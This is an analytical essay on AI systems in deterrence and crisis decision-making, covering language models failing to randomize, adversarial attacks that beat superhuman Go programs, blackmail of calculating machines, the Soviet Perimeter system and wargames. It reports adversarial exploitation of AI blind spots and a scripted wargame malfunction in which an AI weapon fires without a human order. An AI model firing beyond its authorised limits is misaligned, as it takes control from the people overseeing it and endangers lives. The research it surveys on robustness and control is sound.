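Foster (2026), in *Do Language Models Mix?*, tested six models on a variant of matching pennies. Two players each choose one of two sides. One player, the matcher, earns more when the choices match, and the other earns more when they differ. In Foster's variant, the matcher's prize for matching on one side was four times as large as the prize for matching on the other. In equilibrium the matcher should still choose each side half the time, because the opponent could exploit any other pattern. When the models reasoned before answering, all six chose the side with the larger prize at least 95% of the time. People in an earlier experiment chose it 96% of the time.

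This habit is expensive because an opponent can exploit it. With a base prize of $10, the opponent expects $15 a round against a matcher who chooses each side half the time. If the matcher chooses the tempting side 97% of the time, the opponent can pick the other side and expect $19.70.

In many of the answers Foster read, the model worked out the correct mix and then argued for a single choice. One model wrote that in equilibrium it would flip a coin, then continued, "But since I have to pick one". The models also failed to randomize correctly when Foster told them which probabilities to use. If one letter was supposed to be more likely than the other, they chose it almost every time. When Foster asked for an even mix and showed them their earlier choices, five of the six models switched letters from one decision to the next 80% to 99% of the time, which is also easy to predict.

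Training a model to be a helpful assistant may contribute to this, since *Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity* (2025) found that models were better at being random before such training. But these results seem to conflict with the nuclear benchmark, where models changed their answers when nobody wanted them to. Models may vary their answers when the options look evenly balanced and choose consistently when one looks better. Accidental variation is poor protection against exploitation, because its odds don't depend on what an opponent stands to gain.

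A random-number generator helped a great deal. With one, all six models closely followed the probabilities they were given. In the game, however, some models did not always use it when the prizes were unequal. Gemma 4 used it in 98% of decisions when the prizes were equal, but in only 7% when they were not. Even with the generator, an informed opponent could gain an estimated 4% to 14% against four of the six models. Foster found no clear gain against the other two, Claude Haiku 5.5 and GPT-6 Luna.

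Designers could avoid the problem by setting the odds of each action themselves and having ordinary software pick an action at random using those odds. That works if they know what each outcome is worth to both sides, as they do in matching pennies, but in a real crisis they would have to guess those values.

A rule can be clear even when it involves chance. Foster mentions random tax audits, which deter evasion although no taxpayer knows who will be audited. A state could likewise publish the odds of each response and keep only the draw secret. Acting wildly, as Gemini did when it played an unpredictable leader in Payne's tournament, is very different, because an opponent who doesn't know the odds can't tell how much restraint would reduce its risk.

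Published odds are hard to check from outside, though. Suppose a rival takes ten slices of size 1 under the random line, each with a 10% chance of punishment. Even if the state applies the rule honestly, the rival has a 35% chance of escaping punishment every time. It may then conclude that the threat is a bluff and try something bigger. A fixed line that the state has enforced once is much easier to understand.

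### How weak players beat superhuman Go programs

Opponents can also exploit weaknesses that a machine's designers don't know about. The best-known example comes from the board game Go, where programs have played far better than any human for years. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained a program to beat KataGo, one of the strongest Go programs. The attacking program won more than 97% of its games by steering KataGo into serious blunders, although it did not play Go well itself.

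In the most successful attack, KataGo builds a ring of stones around a small enemy group and wrongly evaluates the ring as safe until the attacker captures it. Human experts learned the attack and used it to beat KataGo without a computer's help. It also worked against other Go programs that the attacker had never played.

In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) then tested three defences. They expected defence to be easy in Go because the programs are so strong and an attacker has a limited number of legal moves. For each defence, they trained new attackers against the improved program.

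| Defence | How new attackers did |
|---|---|
| Training KataGo on positions from the ring attack | One won 91% of games with a different trick. Another beat a later version in 56% of games with a larger ring, even when KataGo searched very deeply |
| Nine rounds in which attacker and defender took turns to improve | One won 81% of games. Another won 42% when the defender searched very deeply |
| Replacing KataGo's type of neural network with another | Ring attacks still worked |

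The defended programs usually beat the attacks they had trained against but lost to new versions that a human would have found no harder to stop. New attacks also took little computing power to develop. The attacker that won 81% of its games needed less than 5% of what had gone into training the defender.

A military system might have similar blind spots, and randomising would probably not remove them, because the machine would still misjudge the position. But the attackers in these experiments could play as many practice games as they liked against a copy of their target. A state preparing for a crisis would normally have no copy of its rival's system.

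An opponent might come close to practicing against a state's AI system if the state had built it on a commercial language model, which anyone can pay to use. Foster points out that experience against one agent could help an opponent exploit others that run on the same model. The state's system would still have different instructions and receive different information, and the nuclear benchmark suggests that such differences matter. Letting an opponent inspect the system could reassure both sides, but it would also give the opponent the practice games it needs.

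Secrecy is therefore a more useful defence against this kind of attack than against slicing. But a state that hides everything about its machine also hides which actions the machine will punish, and in the CSIS crisis games such gaps in knowledge made fighting more likely to escalate. A state could sensibly compromise by publishing which actions it will punish and how, while keeping the model and its instructions secret. Rivals would then know what to avoid, but they would have to trust that the machine follows the published rule.

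### Blackmailing a calculator

A rival can use the same kind of threat to restrain a calculating machine or to rob it. Suppose the rival demands an island worth 10 and threatens a punishment that costs 90. The machine gives losses full weight and puts the chance of punishment at 15%. Compared with giving up the island, refusing is worth

0.85 × 10 − 0.15 × 90 = −5

so the machine gives it up. If the rival makes the same demand about another island next month, the sum comes out the same way. After ten demands the machine has given up 100, which is more than the punishment would have cost.

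The machine gives in because 0.15 is above its threshold of 0.10, which is also why the same threat would stop it from seizing an island worth 10. If it counted only a tenth of the loss, its threshold would be 0.53 and it would refuse. A machine that is easy to deter is therefore also easy to blackmail, unless its designers make it treat the two kinds of threat differently. An angry or proud human leader might refuse without doing this calculation.

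Carrying out a threat usually hurts the blackmailer too, so the threat can be hard to believe. *The Theory and Practice of Blackmail* (Ellsberg, 1968) described four ways to make it plausible. The blackmailer can make retreat impossible, put up something it will forfeit by backing down, leave the victim unsure what a rational blackmailer would do, or seem irrational. Against a machine with a threshold of 0.10, the blackmailer only has to raise the machine's estimate of the chance that it will carry out the threat to slightly above one in ten.

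Language models don't necessarily follow this arithmetic. In preliminary tests, Oesterheld and colleagues found that some models seemed inclined never to give in to threats. Others often gave in to pointless threats, such as a threat to spend money on baking pizzas, as readily as to harmful ones. The researchers suspect that pointless threats are rare in the text that models learn from, and that the victim of an odd threat in a story usually has some reason to care. A model that behaved this way in a crisis would be very easy to blackmail, because a rival could threaten something that took almost no effort or resources to carry out.

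### Refusing to pay

One remedy is to build a machine that never gives in to blackmail. Each refusal carries a 15% chance of losing both the island and another 90, for an average loss of 15, whereas giving in means losing 10. Refusing is therefore worse if there is only one demand. But a machine that always gave in would lose 100 over ten demands, and one that always refused would lose less on average if its reputation cut the number of demands to six or fewer. *Factors of extortion scenarios* notes that a victim's response can send a signal to others, so giving in to one blackmailer may attract more.

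A machine can discourage blackmail even if it sometimes gives in. The title of a post by Mikhail Samin, listed on LessWrong's *Blackmail / Extortion* page, describes this aim: "How to Give in to Threats (without incentivizing them)". Suppose the blackmailer gains 10 if the machine gives in. If the machine refuses, the blackmailer carries out the threat 15% of the time and loses 40 when it does, an average loss of 6 per refusal. Blackmail is then profitable on average only if the machine gives in more than 37.5% of the time. A machine that gave in to a random third of demands would make blackmail unprofitable and would risk punishment less often than one that always refused. However, the blackmailer would have to know those odds, and a few early concessions might make it think the machine gives in more often than it does.

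A firm policy of refusing threats also has to hold even when refusing looks like a mistake. Schelling wrote that when Winston Churchill said the British would fight on the beaches, nobody supposed he had stayed up all night checking the calculations again. People believed him because he didn't seem to be calculating. A machine that works out the best choice again in every crisis will find each time that giving in is better, so its designers would have to stop it from reconsidering. If they did, and the blackmailer was equally committed, the blackmailer would carry out the threat.

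Surrogate goals, the method that Oesterheld and colleagues tested, would make that outcome less harmful, because the blackmailer would burn its own money instead of hurting the victim. But the blackmailer is still just as likely to get the island, so the method doesn't make blackmail less attractive.

The hardest part of having an AI refuse blackmail is deciding what counts as blackmail. An AI that ignored every threat could not be deterred at all, so its designers might tell it to heed warnings against taking what belongs to others but refuse demands for what its own state already has. In many disputes, though, the two sides disagree about what belongs to whom. In 1962 Kennedy saw the missiles in Cuba as a new threat that the Soviet Union had to remove. Khrushchev could have seen Kennedy's demand as an attempt to make him give up defensive weapons that he had placed on an ally's territory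 with its consent. A Soviet AI with orders never to yield to blackmail might well have refused to remove them.

A state could reduce the confusion by publishing a short list of things it will never give up under threat. Rivals would know which demands were pointless, and the AI could still respond to other threats as usual. But rivals would also know that a frightening enough threat might get them anything not on the list.

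## Does automation that makes threats believable also make a state harder to deter?

A state whose machine never gives in to blackmail can also use that machine to make threats. Many threats are hard to believe because carrying them out would ruin the state that made them. If a machine that ignores such losses makes the decision, opponents have more reason to believe the threat. But they also lose a way to stop the state from carrying it out, because the machine ignores their counter-threats too.

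Schwartz and Horowitz (2026) develop the first half of this argument in *Delegating Destruction*, pointing out that a computer takes the consequences of nuclear war into account only if someone has programmed it to. They quote the political scientist Dan Reiter, who calls handing a commitment to a computer perhaps the most extreme way for leaders to tie their own hands, because "a computer is untroubled if an action is genocidal or suicidal". Other ways of tying hands, such as putting missiles on high alert or risking audience costs, still leave the final decision to a person.

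Both halves of the argument follow from the deterrence model. Suppose a state has seized a province and threatens a nuclear strike if anyone tries to take it back. It would gain 10 by striking without punishment and lose 90 if its opponent retaliated, and the chance of retaliation is 80%. For a leader with full cost weight, striking is worth 0.2 × 10 − 0.8 × 90, or −70, so the leader would not strike, and the opponent knows it. For a machine with a cost weight of zero, striking is worth 2, so the machine would strike. Giving the machine the decision makes the state's threat believable, but it also raises the threshold, the chance of retaliation needed to deter the strike, from 0.10 to 1, so the opponent's promise to retaliate no longer deters the strike.

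Automation makes a state harder to deter only from the act it has automated. If a machine guards a conquered province but people still decide whether to invade a second one, threats can still stop the invasion. The effect also depends on how much the opponent has left to threaten. Automating the defense of a conquered province weakens deterrence more than automating retaliation for the destruction of the country's cities, because the opponent still has its whole arsenal to threaten with. After the cities are destroyed, counter-threats would have lost most of their effect even if people were deciding whether to fire.

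### Schelling's roulette wheel

A threat can work even if it isn't certain to be carried out. In *The Strategy of Conflict*, first published in 1960, Schelling (1980) described the "threat that leaves something to chance", one of the two ideas behind Payne's Universal Schelling Machine. A state may be unable to convince anyone that it would choose total war, but it can still take steps, such as starting a limited war, that might lead to total war whether or not either side wants it. If the risk is one in twenty and the opponent defies the threat, the state has a nineteen-in-twenty chance of escaping disaster. The threat also keeps its force afterwards, because escaping once doesn't make the next such risk any smaller.

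With the usual prize of 10 and loss of 90, a 15% risk of war is enough to stop a leader who counts the loss in full. A machine certain to fire would also stop that leader. But if the leader misread the warning or could not recall the troops in time, the machine would make war certain, while the 15% risk would leave an 85% chance of avoiding it. To stop an opponent that counts only a tenth of the loss, the risk would have to exceed about 53%, which would cut the chance of avoiding war after such a mistake to less than about 47%.

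Schelling also imagined an automatic device for compellence, a little black box containing a roulette wheel. The wheel spins once a day, with a known chance of starting a total war, and the owner can't stop it until the other side meets the owner's demands. The wheel keeps spinning while the other side complies, so if the daily chance is too high, war will probably start before it can finish. Suppose the owner gains 10 if the other side withdraws and loses 90 if war comes first, and that withdrawing takes five days. At 1% a day, the total risk of war is about 5% and the owner's expected gain is about 5. At 20% a day, the risk is 67% and the owner's expected loss is about 57. The box is worth starting only if the daily chance is below about 2%.

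In a footnote, Schelling suggested that the tactic might be less risky the more automatic the box was. If the owner could switch it off, the opponent might wait to see who panicked first while the wheel kept spinning. Johnson applies the same reasoning to AI and adds that backing down may do less damage to a leader's reputation when the danger comes from something outside both leaders' control, because the crisis is less of a test of wills. He also sees more ways for such a device to fail, for example if hackers corrupt its data or third parties fake an attack.

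### How automatic was Perimeter?

The extreme case is the doomsday machine that Herman Kahn, a nuclear strategist at RAND, imagined in 1960. *Herman Kahn's Doomsday Machine* (Kahn, 2014), a magazine extract from his book, describes a computer linked to bombs that would destroy the Earth if anyone attacked the United States, with no way to stop it. Kahn did not want anyone to build it. In an extract published by WTTW, his former colleague Daniel Ellsberg recalls that Kahn thought the machine was too inflexible and automatic to control and that a failure would kill too many people.

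The Soviet Union built something less drastic, known as Perimeter or Dead Hand. On 13 November 1984, American intelligence tracked two Soviet missiles launched 40 minutes apart. Blair (1993) reports in *Russia's Doomsday Weapons* that the launches tested a system for retaliating after an attack had killed the leadership. Blair, a former American missile launch officer, based his account on interviews with American officials and with Russians who had designed and operated the system.

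In Blair's account, the general staff first activates a special radio station by sending it part of the codes that unlock the missiles. If the station's instruments then detect nearby nuclear explosions and a break in contact with the general staff, the system forms a launch order and transmits it to rockets that carry radio equipment. These rockets take off automatically and fly over the missile fields for about 30 minutes, signalling the nuclear missiles below to fire without any action by their crews. A small team at the radio station carries out some mechanical steps, and everything else is automatic. The Independent reported at the time that other specialists thought Blair's claim unlikely but not impossible.

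The 1984 test is good evidence that the command rockets worked, but whether sensors alone could launch them is disputed. Viktor Surikov, whose team designed the automatic trigger, told an American interviewer in 1993 that two senior officials had approved it but Marshal Sergei Akhromeev had rejected it, so it "was never realized" (Hines, Mishulovich and Shull 1995, *Soviet Intentions 1965-1985*). Surikov said Akhromeev had acted on the advice of General Varfolomei Korobushin, who had told the same interviewer about the system months earlier.

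The other Soviet witnesses disagree. In *Previously Classified Interviews with Former Soviet Officials Reveal U.S. Strategic Intelligence Failure*, Burr and Savranskaya (2009) report that General Andrian Danilevich said the military had considered automatic systems "too dangerous and unreliable" and stopped developing them. Several others said the trigger was in place but commanders would activate it only in a crisis. Schwartz and Horowitz describe a version between these accounts, in which sensor readings caused the system to pass launch authority to an officer in a protected bunker. Surikov's testimony deserves some weight, since a designer has little reason to deny that his own invention entered service, but it survives only as a summary from the interviewer's notes.

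The Soviets kept Perimeter secret, so it doesn't show that automation makes threats more believable. Slate cites the joke in *Dr. Strangelove* that a doomsday machine is pointless if nobody knows about it. ABC News' *Russia's 'Doomsday Machine' Still Ready for Action?* reports that when the journalist Nicholas Thompson described Perimeter to James Woolsey, a former CIA director, Woolsey said he hoped the Soviets had been more sensible than that. Thompson thinks the Soviets also built it "to deter themselves", as quoted in The Dish's *The Soviet Doomsday Machine* (2009). Leaders who trust that retaliation will follow even if they die have less reason to launch on a doubtful warning.

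The system may still exist. The blog Russian Defense Policy quotes the Russian general Viktor Yesin as saying that it works and that Russia has improved it. He added that by the time it were activated, Russia could launch only the few missiles that had survived the first strike.

The American equivalent relied on people. Blair writes that from the 1950s until at least the mid-1980s, military commanders had authority to order nuclear retaliation if they lost contact with national leaders and saw signs of nuclear explosions on American soil.

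In 2019 Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin argued in War on the Rocks that the United States needed a Dead Hand of its own. Advocates of such systems argue that hypersonic weapons and stealthy cruise missiles could leave leaders too little time to order retaliation. Schwartz and Horowitz note that very few scholars want to automate the use of nuclear weapons.

### Testing an automated threat in Britain

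Schwartz and Horowitz tested whether automation makes a threat more believable by asking people in Britain about an imaginary crisis in 2030. In the scenario, Russia has invaded Estonia, a NATO member. Vladimir Putin threatens to launch at least one nuclear weapon at targets in Britain and elsewhere in Europe at the first sign that NATO is using missiles or strike aircraft against his troops.

In the first study, half of the participants read that Putin would make the final decision. The other half read that Russia's AI would launch automatically if early-warning systems detected a NATO missile launch or the deployment of strike aircraft, and that a computer would make the final decision. Everyone then estimated the chance that Russia would use nuclear weapons if NATO crossed Putin's line, and said whether Britain should join in crossing it. The table compares answers to the automated threat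 with answers to the human one.

| Study | Participants | Estimated chance of nuclear use if NATO crosses the line | Support for crossing the line | Estimated chance of accidental nuclear use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, September 2023 | 800 members of the public | 12.3 points higher | Lower, with 20% strongly opposed instead of 10.9% | Over 13 points higher |
| 2, February 2024 | About 1,060 members of the public | Higher | Lower, but not significantly | Higher |
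| 3, October 2024 | 117 Members of Parliament | About 39% for both threats | About 9 points lower | No significant difference |

The second study left out the sentences about who would make the final decision, because a real automated system might include an override. The effect on support for crossing the line may have depended on the first study's starker wording, or the second study may have missed a small effect. Even in the first study, 42% to 47% of participants supported crossing the line.

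Schwartz and Horowitz acknowledge that their results are somewhat inconsistent. They expected automation to make the threat more believable and so make people more willing to back down. Among the public, automation made the threat more believable in both studies but clearly reduced support for crossing the line in only one. Among MPs, it reduced support without making the threat more believable. There were too few MPs to split into groups, so each read both versions in random order, which means their results aren't directly comparable with the public's.

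One explanation in the paper is that MPs felt less sure of their estimates when a computer was in charge. In the deterrence model, that should make no difference, because an MP who is sure the chance is 39% faces the same average risk as one who thinks it equally likely to be 9% or 69%. The explanation works only if uncertainty itself deters people. The paper also suggests that MPs might have found backing down easier to justify to voters if they could blame an unprecedented machine. That fits the model better, because it makes restraint less damaging to MPs and therefore lowers the threshold. It also resembles Johnson's point about tests of wills.

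An MP who believed the 39% estimate and still favoured the strikes must have thought restraint would be very bad. With the usual prize and loss, the MP would have to count abandoning Estonia as a loss of more than 29 for the threshold to rise above 39%. Automation is unlikely to frighten many people who feel that strongly about an ally.

The studies test only how human targets respond to an automated threat, so they don't show how an AI decision-maker on NATO's side would respond. They also can't show whether automation makes Russia harder to deter, because nobody in the scenario threatens Russia in return.

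Participants also read that British and American intelligence had confirmed Putin's order and, in the automated version, that the system was on. A real government would have to persuade its opponents that such reports were true, perhaps by demonstrating the system. A doubtful claim might still have some effect. Suppose NATO thinks that an automated system would fire 90% of the time and that Putin himself would do so 5% of the time. If NATO sees only a one-in-ten chance that the system is on, its estimate that Russia would fire is 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.05, or 13.5%, which is enough to deter a leader with a threshold of 10%. But a state without an automated system could make the same claim, and opponents would soon learn to discount it.

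### When both sides commit before they know

If both drivers in a game of chicken throw out their steering wheels at the same moment, each has made a believable threat, but they still crash. Schelling warned that war can begin this way, when two governments misjudge each other's commitments and end up in positions that neither will abandon.

The danger depends on how quickly each state learns that the other has switched on its automated system. Suppose two states dispute a prize worth 10, and each plans to switch on its system at a random moment in a 30-day crisis. A state that learns in time that its rival has done so first leaves its own system off and gives up the prize. If both systems are on, each state loses 90.

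| Time before a state learns of its rival's commitment | Chance that both commit | Average result for each state |
|---|---|---|
| 3 days | 19% | −13 |
| 1 day | 7% | −1 |
| 6 hours | 2% | +3 |

Keeping such systems secret is therefore dangerous for their owners as well as their opponents. Even if a state plans to announce its system next week, until then it runs all the risks of having the system without any influence on its opponents' decisions.

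Two automated systems can go decades without firing if each responds only to a nuclear attack. But conflicting conditions can lead to war. Suppose one side's machine will launch if NATO strikes Russian troops in Estonia, and the other side's will strike those troops unless they leave by Friday. If the troops stay, war begins on Friday, even though both machines work perfectly and both governments would rather avoid it. When the conditions are compatible, a false launch by one machine would still set off the other. If each has a 1% chance of a false launch in a year, the yearly chance of nuclear war is about 2%.

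### Is it worth fielding a machine that is hard to deter?

A government that decides before a crisis how much weight a machine gives to losses is playing chicken at an earlier stage. If both sides use machines that count losses in full, neither gains on average in the equilibrium described earlier. The table shows the average result for the state making the choice, assuming each side can see the other's machine before the crisis.

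| The state's machine | Rival's machine counts losses in full | Rival's machine ignores losses |
|---|---|---|
| Counts losses in full | 0 | 0 |
| Ignores losses | 10 | −90 |

So a state does have a reason to field a machine that is hard to deter, but only if it thinks its rival is less than 10% likely to do the same. Once the rival has visibly done so, a cautious machine is the better choice. Each state therefore has an incentive to be first, which makes the early period, when nobody is sure who has fielded such a machine, the most dangerous.

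A state's machine doesn't have to be completely indifferent to loss to resist its rivals' threats. If rivals can never make punishment seem more than 40% likely, a machine that counts only a tenth of the loss will stand firm against all of them, because it backs down only when punishment seems more than 53% likely. It would still hold back if punishment became nearly certain, but two such machines would often collide.

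If threats of punishment stop working, rivals can also respond in ways the table leaves out, such as strengthening their defences or trying to destroy the machine before a crisis begins. An earlier version of the British research, *Out of the Loop* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2025), found that automated threats made the public see Russia as more threatening and raised support for military spending, compared with vague threats that didn't mention nuclear weapons. But the first study found no significant difference on either measure between automated threats and explicit human ones. Most of this backlash therefore seems to come from the explicit nuclear threat rather than from automation, though opinions were already so hostile that they had little room to get worse.

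Accidents could outweigh the gains even if rivals did nothing. Suppose a system that is always on helps a state win a dispute worth 10 once a decade, an average gain of 1 a year. If a mistaken launch would do 90 worth of harm, the system is worth having only if the chance of such a launch is below about 1.1% a year. Switching the system on only in a crisis, as some of the Soviet witnesses described, would reduce the time in which an accident could happen. But Blair and Schelling both thought an accidental launch was most likely during a crisis.

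### Why leaders might keep the decision

Leaders may refuse to automate a threat even when it would help them win a dispute. They would have to give up the ability to change their minds, and they might not trust the machine to recognise an attack. On 26 September 1983, a Soviet early-warning system reported incoming American missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, judged it a false alarm and did not pass the warning on. Perimeter, as Blair described it, would not have fired that night, because no bombs had exploded and the general staff was still in contact. The machine in the British experiment might well have fired in a similar case, because it needed only a warning of a missile launch.

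Requiring several signs of attack reduces false alarms, but the signs can have a common cause. If terrorists exploded a nuclear bomb in Moscow, the instruments would detect a real explosion, which might also cut off contact with the general staff.

Fear can make a leader's threats harder to believe and also make the leader want to keep control of the weapons. Burr and Savranskaya report that Leonid Brezhnev trembled when asked to push a button in a 1972 exercise, after a briefing that put Soviet deaths in a nuclear war at 80 million. He asked his defence minister whether it was definitely an exercise. An American who had seen this might have doubted that Brezhnev would ever retaliate, which is an argument for automation. But a man who trembled at an exercise would probably not want a machine to launch the missiles without him. If Surikov and Danilevich are right, Soviet commanders also preferred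 to leave the last step of a launch to a person, even though they feared an American first strike.

Relying on a person to carry out a launch order may weaken deterrence very little. Suppose an officer would obey the order only half the time. An attacker who counts losses in full would still face a 50% chance of retaliation, five times the 10% needed to deter them. But a 50% chance would not deter a machine that counts only a tenth of the loss, because its threshold is 53%. A state that fields such a machine therefore gives its rival a reason to remove the officer from the launch process.

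## Can threats work on the people behind the machine?

Even if a machine doesn't respond to threats, an opponent might prevent its attack by deterring the people behind it. Engineers wrote its objective, a government chose to deploy it, and an officer may be able to turn it off, and all of these people can fear a war. Whether a threat works on them depends largely on when they receive it, because they can change what the machine does at only a few points.

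| Where a threat can act | Who has to understand it | Rough time available | What can block it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing the machine's objective | Designers and the officials who instruct them | Months or years | Nobody has made the threat yet, or the designers never hear of it |
| Deciding to delegate | Political leaders and senior commanders | Months, or hours in a crisis | They trust the machine too much, or expect to blame an accident |
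| Setting limits before a crisis | Military planners | Until the crisis begins | Planners fear that a rival will exploit the limits |
| Overriding the machine | The officer on duty, and anyone whose permission that officer needs | Minutes, or less than a second | Speed, lost communications, too much information |

### Before the machine is running

A threat can influence designers only if they know about it while they are designing the machine. If a rival has said for years that it would answer an attack on its satellites by bombing power stations, designers can deduct points from the machine's score for any power stations lost. They can't do that for a threat the rival first makes during a crisis. Language models are a partial exception, since their owners can rewrite their instructions in minutes.

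Leaders who are deciding whether to switch a machine on can respond to newer threats, but they have to know how the machine is likely to behave. Suppose an admiral gains 2 by letting the fleet's defences fire without approval. If the defences sink a foreign ship by mistake, there is a 50% chance of retaliation, which would mean a loss of 90. At a 1% risk of such a mistake, the expected loss is 0.45 and the admiral switches the system on. At a 5% risk, the expected loss is 2.25 and the admiral leaves it off. The threat is the same in both cases, so an admiral who believes the risk is 1% when it is actually 5% will switch the system on despite a threat that should have deterred them.

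Owners may also hope to escape punishment by blaming the machine. Leys (2018), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Crises*, imagines a Russian air-defence battery shooting down a Turkish jet with politicians on board. Russia blames a fault in the automatic targeting, and nobody can check. Leys thinks the excuse could help governments avoid a war they don't want, though some might retaliate anyway to protect their credibility. But the excuse also weakens deterrence. Suppose a leader will hold back if the chance of punishment is at least 10%, and expects it to be 15%. If the excuse would work half the time, the chance falls to 7.5% and the leader attacks. A state could prevent this by announcing that it will treat whatever a machine does as its owner's decision, but it would then have to punish some owners for real accidents.

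Planners can also limit in advance where a machine may go and what it may shoot at. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, and Stanford's Hoover Institution ran a wargame about such limits, set in a future South China Sea crisis in which both sides had large uncrewed forces. According to Breaking Defense's *Avoiding accidental armageddon* (2024), the expert players concluded that the United States and its allies should adopt safety rules for uncrewed vessels and aircraft even if China refused to, or agreed and then cheated. Tom Shugart, the retired submarine commander who convened the game, said the United States probably wouldn't give up much, because it would likely program its vehicles that way anyway. Existing agreements fit these machines badly because some require lookouts on duty at all hours and others cover only ships and aircraft with crews.

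The opponent also has to know about the limits. Sacks gives the example of a blockade by autonomous vessels that attack any foreign ship that comes within a set distance. Such a blockade is most stable when the vessels reliably do what their owner intends and the approaching side knows the distance.

### Why speed removes the override first

American warships carry an automatic gun called Phalanx as a last defence against incoming missiles. Crews can set it to fire by itself because, as Leys notes, they could lose the ship while waiting for a sailor's approval.

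If a system has to fire within 30 seconds of detecting a missile, an officer at the console who needs 15 seconds to check the screen can still stop it, but a president who needs a five-minute briefing can't. The president is probably the person the other side has been threatening. If a faster missile cuts the time to 10 seconds, the officer is too late as well. Designers still have months to write the system's objective, and planners still have months to set its limits.

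Military systems vary in speed. An article from Japan's Sasakawa Peace Foundation lists cyber defence, electronic warfare and missile defence among the systems that work at machine speed. Planning software, loitering weapons and automated supply systems work slowly enough for people to step in. A threat made during a crisis therefore has a better chance of stopping a drone that circles for hours than a program that responds to a cyberattack.

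Speed may eventually affect the earlier decisions too. Leys argues that a growing advantage from moving first gives states a reason to build autonomous weapons now and think about strategy later. A leader who expects to have no time to override the machine may also delegate at the first sign of trouble, before the opponent has said what it will do.

People can lose the ability to override an AI even when they have enough time. Slovic and Lin (2026), in *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war*, warn that AI could overwhelm decision-makers with information in a crisis. An officer with 400 alerts on the screen may not find the one that matters. Communications can also fail. The Belfer Center's *The Autonomous Arsenal in Defense of Taiwan* describes fully autonomous weapons designed to complete a mission where jamming makes contact impossible.

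In one of Leys's scenarios, the United States sends autonomous submersibles to sink Chinese warships, and then each side destroys much of the other's satellite network. Two weeks later the United Nations arranges a ceasefire. A submersible that hasn't received news of it sinks a Chinese cruiser, American officials admit that they can't call the others off, and China abandons the talks. By then no Chinese threat could stop the submersibles, even if every American leader wanted to comply.

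A time limit on the submersibles' orders could have replaced the missing override. If the orders had expired after ten days without contact, the cruiser would have survived. But an opponent that learned of the limit could jam communications until the orders expired, which is a reason for planners to keep such limits long or secret.

### RAND's wargame

RAND's *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020), by Yuna Huh Wong and colleagues, describes the best-known game about these problems. Johnson cites the study as evidence against machines' ability to read signals. In an interview, RAND's *The Serious Side of Gaming* (2020), Wong says the game is set in a future in which China dominates its region, the United States, Japan and South Korea try to balance against it, and all of them have AI and autonomous weapons. The researchers wanted to know whether making decisions at machine speed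 would also cause a conflict to escalate at machine speed.

The Sasakawa Peace Foundation article gives an account of the moves:

1. China declared that it would impose its will on the region. The United States launched a cyberattack that disconnected a Chinese aircraft carrier from the central AI system advising its commanders. The carrier was so old-fashioned that this made little difference.
2. Japan and the United States held exercises around the disputed Senkaku Islands with their ships' missile defences on full automatic. China simply watched.
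3. China's AI sent one destroyer to blockade one Japanese port. The Americans could see no point in it, and the blockade failed.
4. China began unrestricted submarine operations and sank an uncrewed Japanese cargo ship. It then shot down uncrewed aircraft that were hunting its submarines.
5. Japan and the United States sank a Chinese submarine with a crew on board, causing the first deaths.
6. China fired missiles at the Japanese and American fleets, which took casualties and withdrew out of range. China declared victory.

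The American side said that if the game had continued, it would have considered attacking China's carriers.

China left many battlefield decisions to AI but had crews in its submarines and ships, while Japan and the United States kept people in charge of decisions and relied more on uncrewed forces. RAND considered the Japanese and American approach much less likely to lead to escalation, because people could intervene and losing a machine gave them less reason to retaliate. But it also left Japan and the United States reacting to China, which largely decided when the conflict would get worse.

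RAND's summary reports that the speed of autonomous systems led to inadvertent escalation, and Wong recalls machines escalating in ways that people "didn't expect and couldn't manage". The sequence of moves supports Wong's point about surprise better than the summary's point about speed. People on the Japanese and American side chose to sink the submarine after China had destroyed several machines. China apparently thought those attacks were safe because nobody was on board. If the Japanese and American side had warned that it would answer further attacks on uncrewed aircraft by sinking crewed submarines, the people behind China's AI would at least have had a threat to consider.

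RAND reports that players also showed resolve by changing how much autonomy they gave their machines. But China's response to the automatic missile defences suggests that an opponent may feel little pressure from a setting it can't see in operation.

The study was exploratory and covered only conventional conflict. It rests on a single game, and nobody played the same crisis with ordinary crewed forces, so we can't tell how much of the escalation came from the machines. According to Payne, players also had to imagine the autonomous systems. The game is useful for finding ways deterrence could fail, but it can't show how often those failures would occur.

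### Players who kept control and lost it anyway

The Hoover Institution has since run games in which human players decide how much to delegate. In the Vox article *How AI could make wars go nuclear*, Keating (2026) describes playing one in autumn 2025 with congressional-style staffers and China specialists.

Keating's team advised China's president during a standoff over Taiwan. A naval commander asked to turn on an AI system that could coordinate the defences of every ship in the region. It had been right 95% of the time in tests but had never been used in combat. The team let the commander use it only in a mode that required a human order before firing. A few days later it malfunctioned and fired without an order, killing American troops, and American politicians called for revenge.

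Every group in that game kept a human in the loop, however dangerous the crisis became. This suggests that people responsible for such a decision are cautious about delegating it, so threats can work on them. The malfunction was scripted, so it doesn't show how often a real system would escape its limits, but it does show how threats could deter the people and still fail to stop the machine.

AI can also be on the side making the threats. In *Artificial Instinct* (2024), a report from George Mason University's National Security Institute, China faced an American national security council run by people in one game and by AI in another. The human council decided not to fight for Taiwan's outlying islands of Kinmen and Matsu, but it sent escorted ships through the Chinese blockade and told China that it regarded an attack on an American satellite as an act of war. China backed down. The AI council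 acted more cautiously, and China invaded Taiwan. Two games with different moves can't establish that AI makes weaker threats, but they illustrate how an opponent may interpret caution as permission to act.

### What does it cost to lose a machine?

In October 2015 Turkey shot down a Russian drone, and Russia publicly ignored it. A month later Turkey shot down a crewed Russian jet, and Russia bombed Turkish-backed rebels and supply convoys in Syria. *Wargame of Drones* (Lin-Greenberg, 2022) uses these two cases to introduce an experiment on whether governments react less strongly to losing a drone than to losing a crewed aircraft.

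Lin-Greenberg divided 28 people with military experience into seven teams and gave them 30 minutes to plan a response to the loss of an American reconnaissance aircraft. Four teams read that the aircraft was a drone, and three read that it had a crew of four, all of whom were killed. The scenarios were otherwise identical. All three teams that read about a crew recommended military strikes, and none of the drone teams did. If three of the seven teams would have recommended strikes regardless of which aircraft was lost, random assignment would have had a 1 in 35 chance of producing this result.

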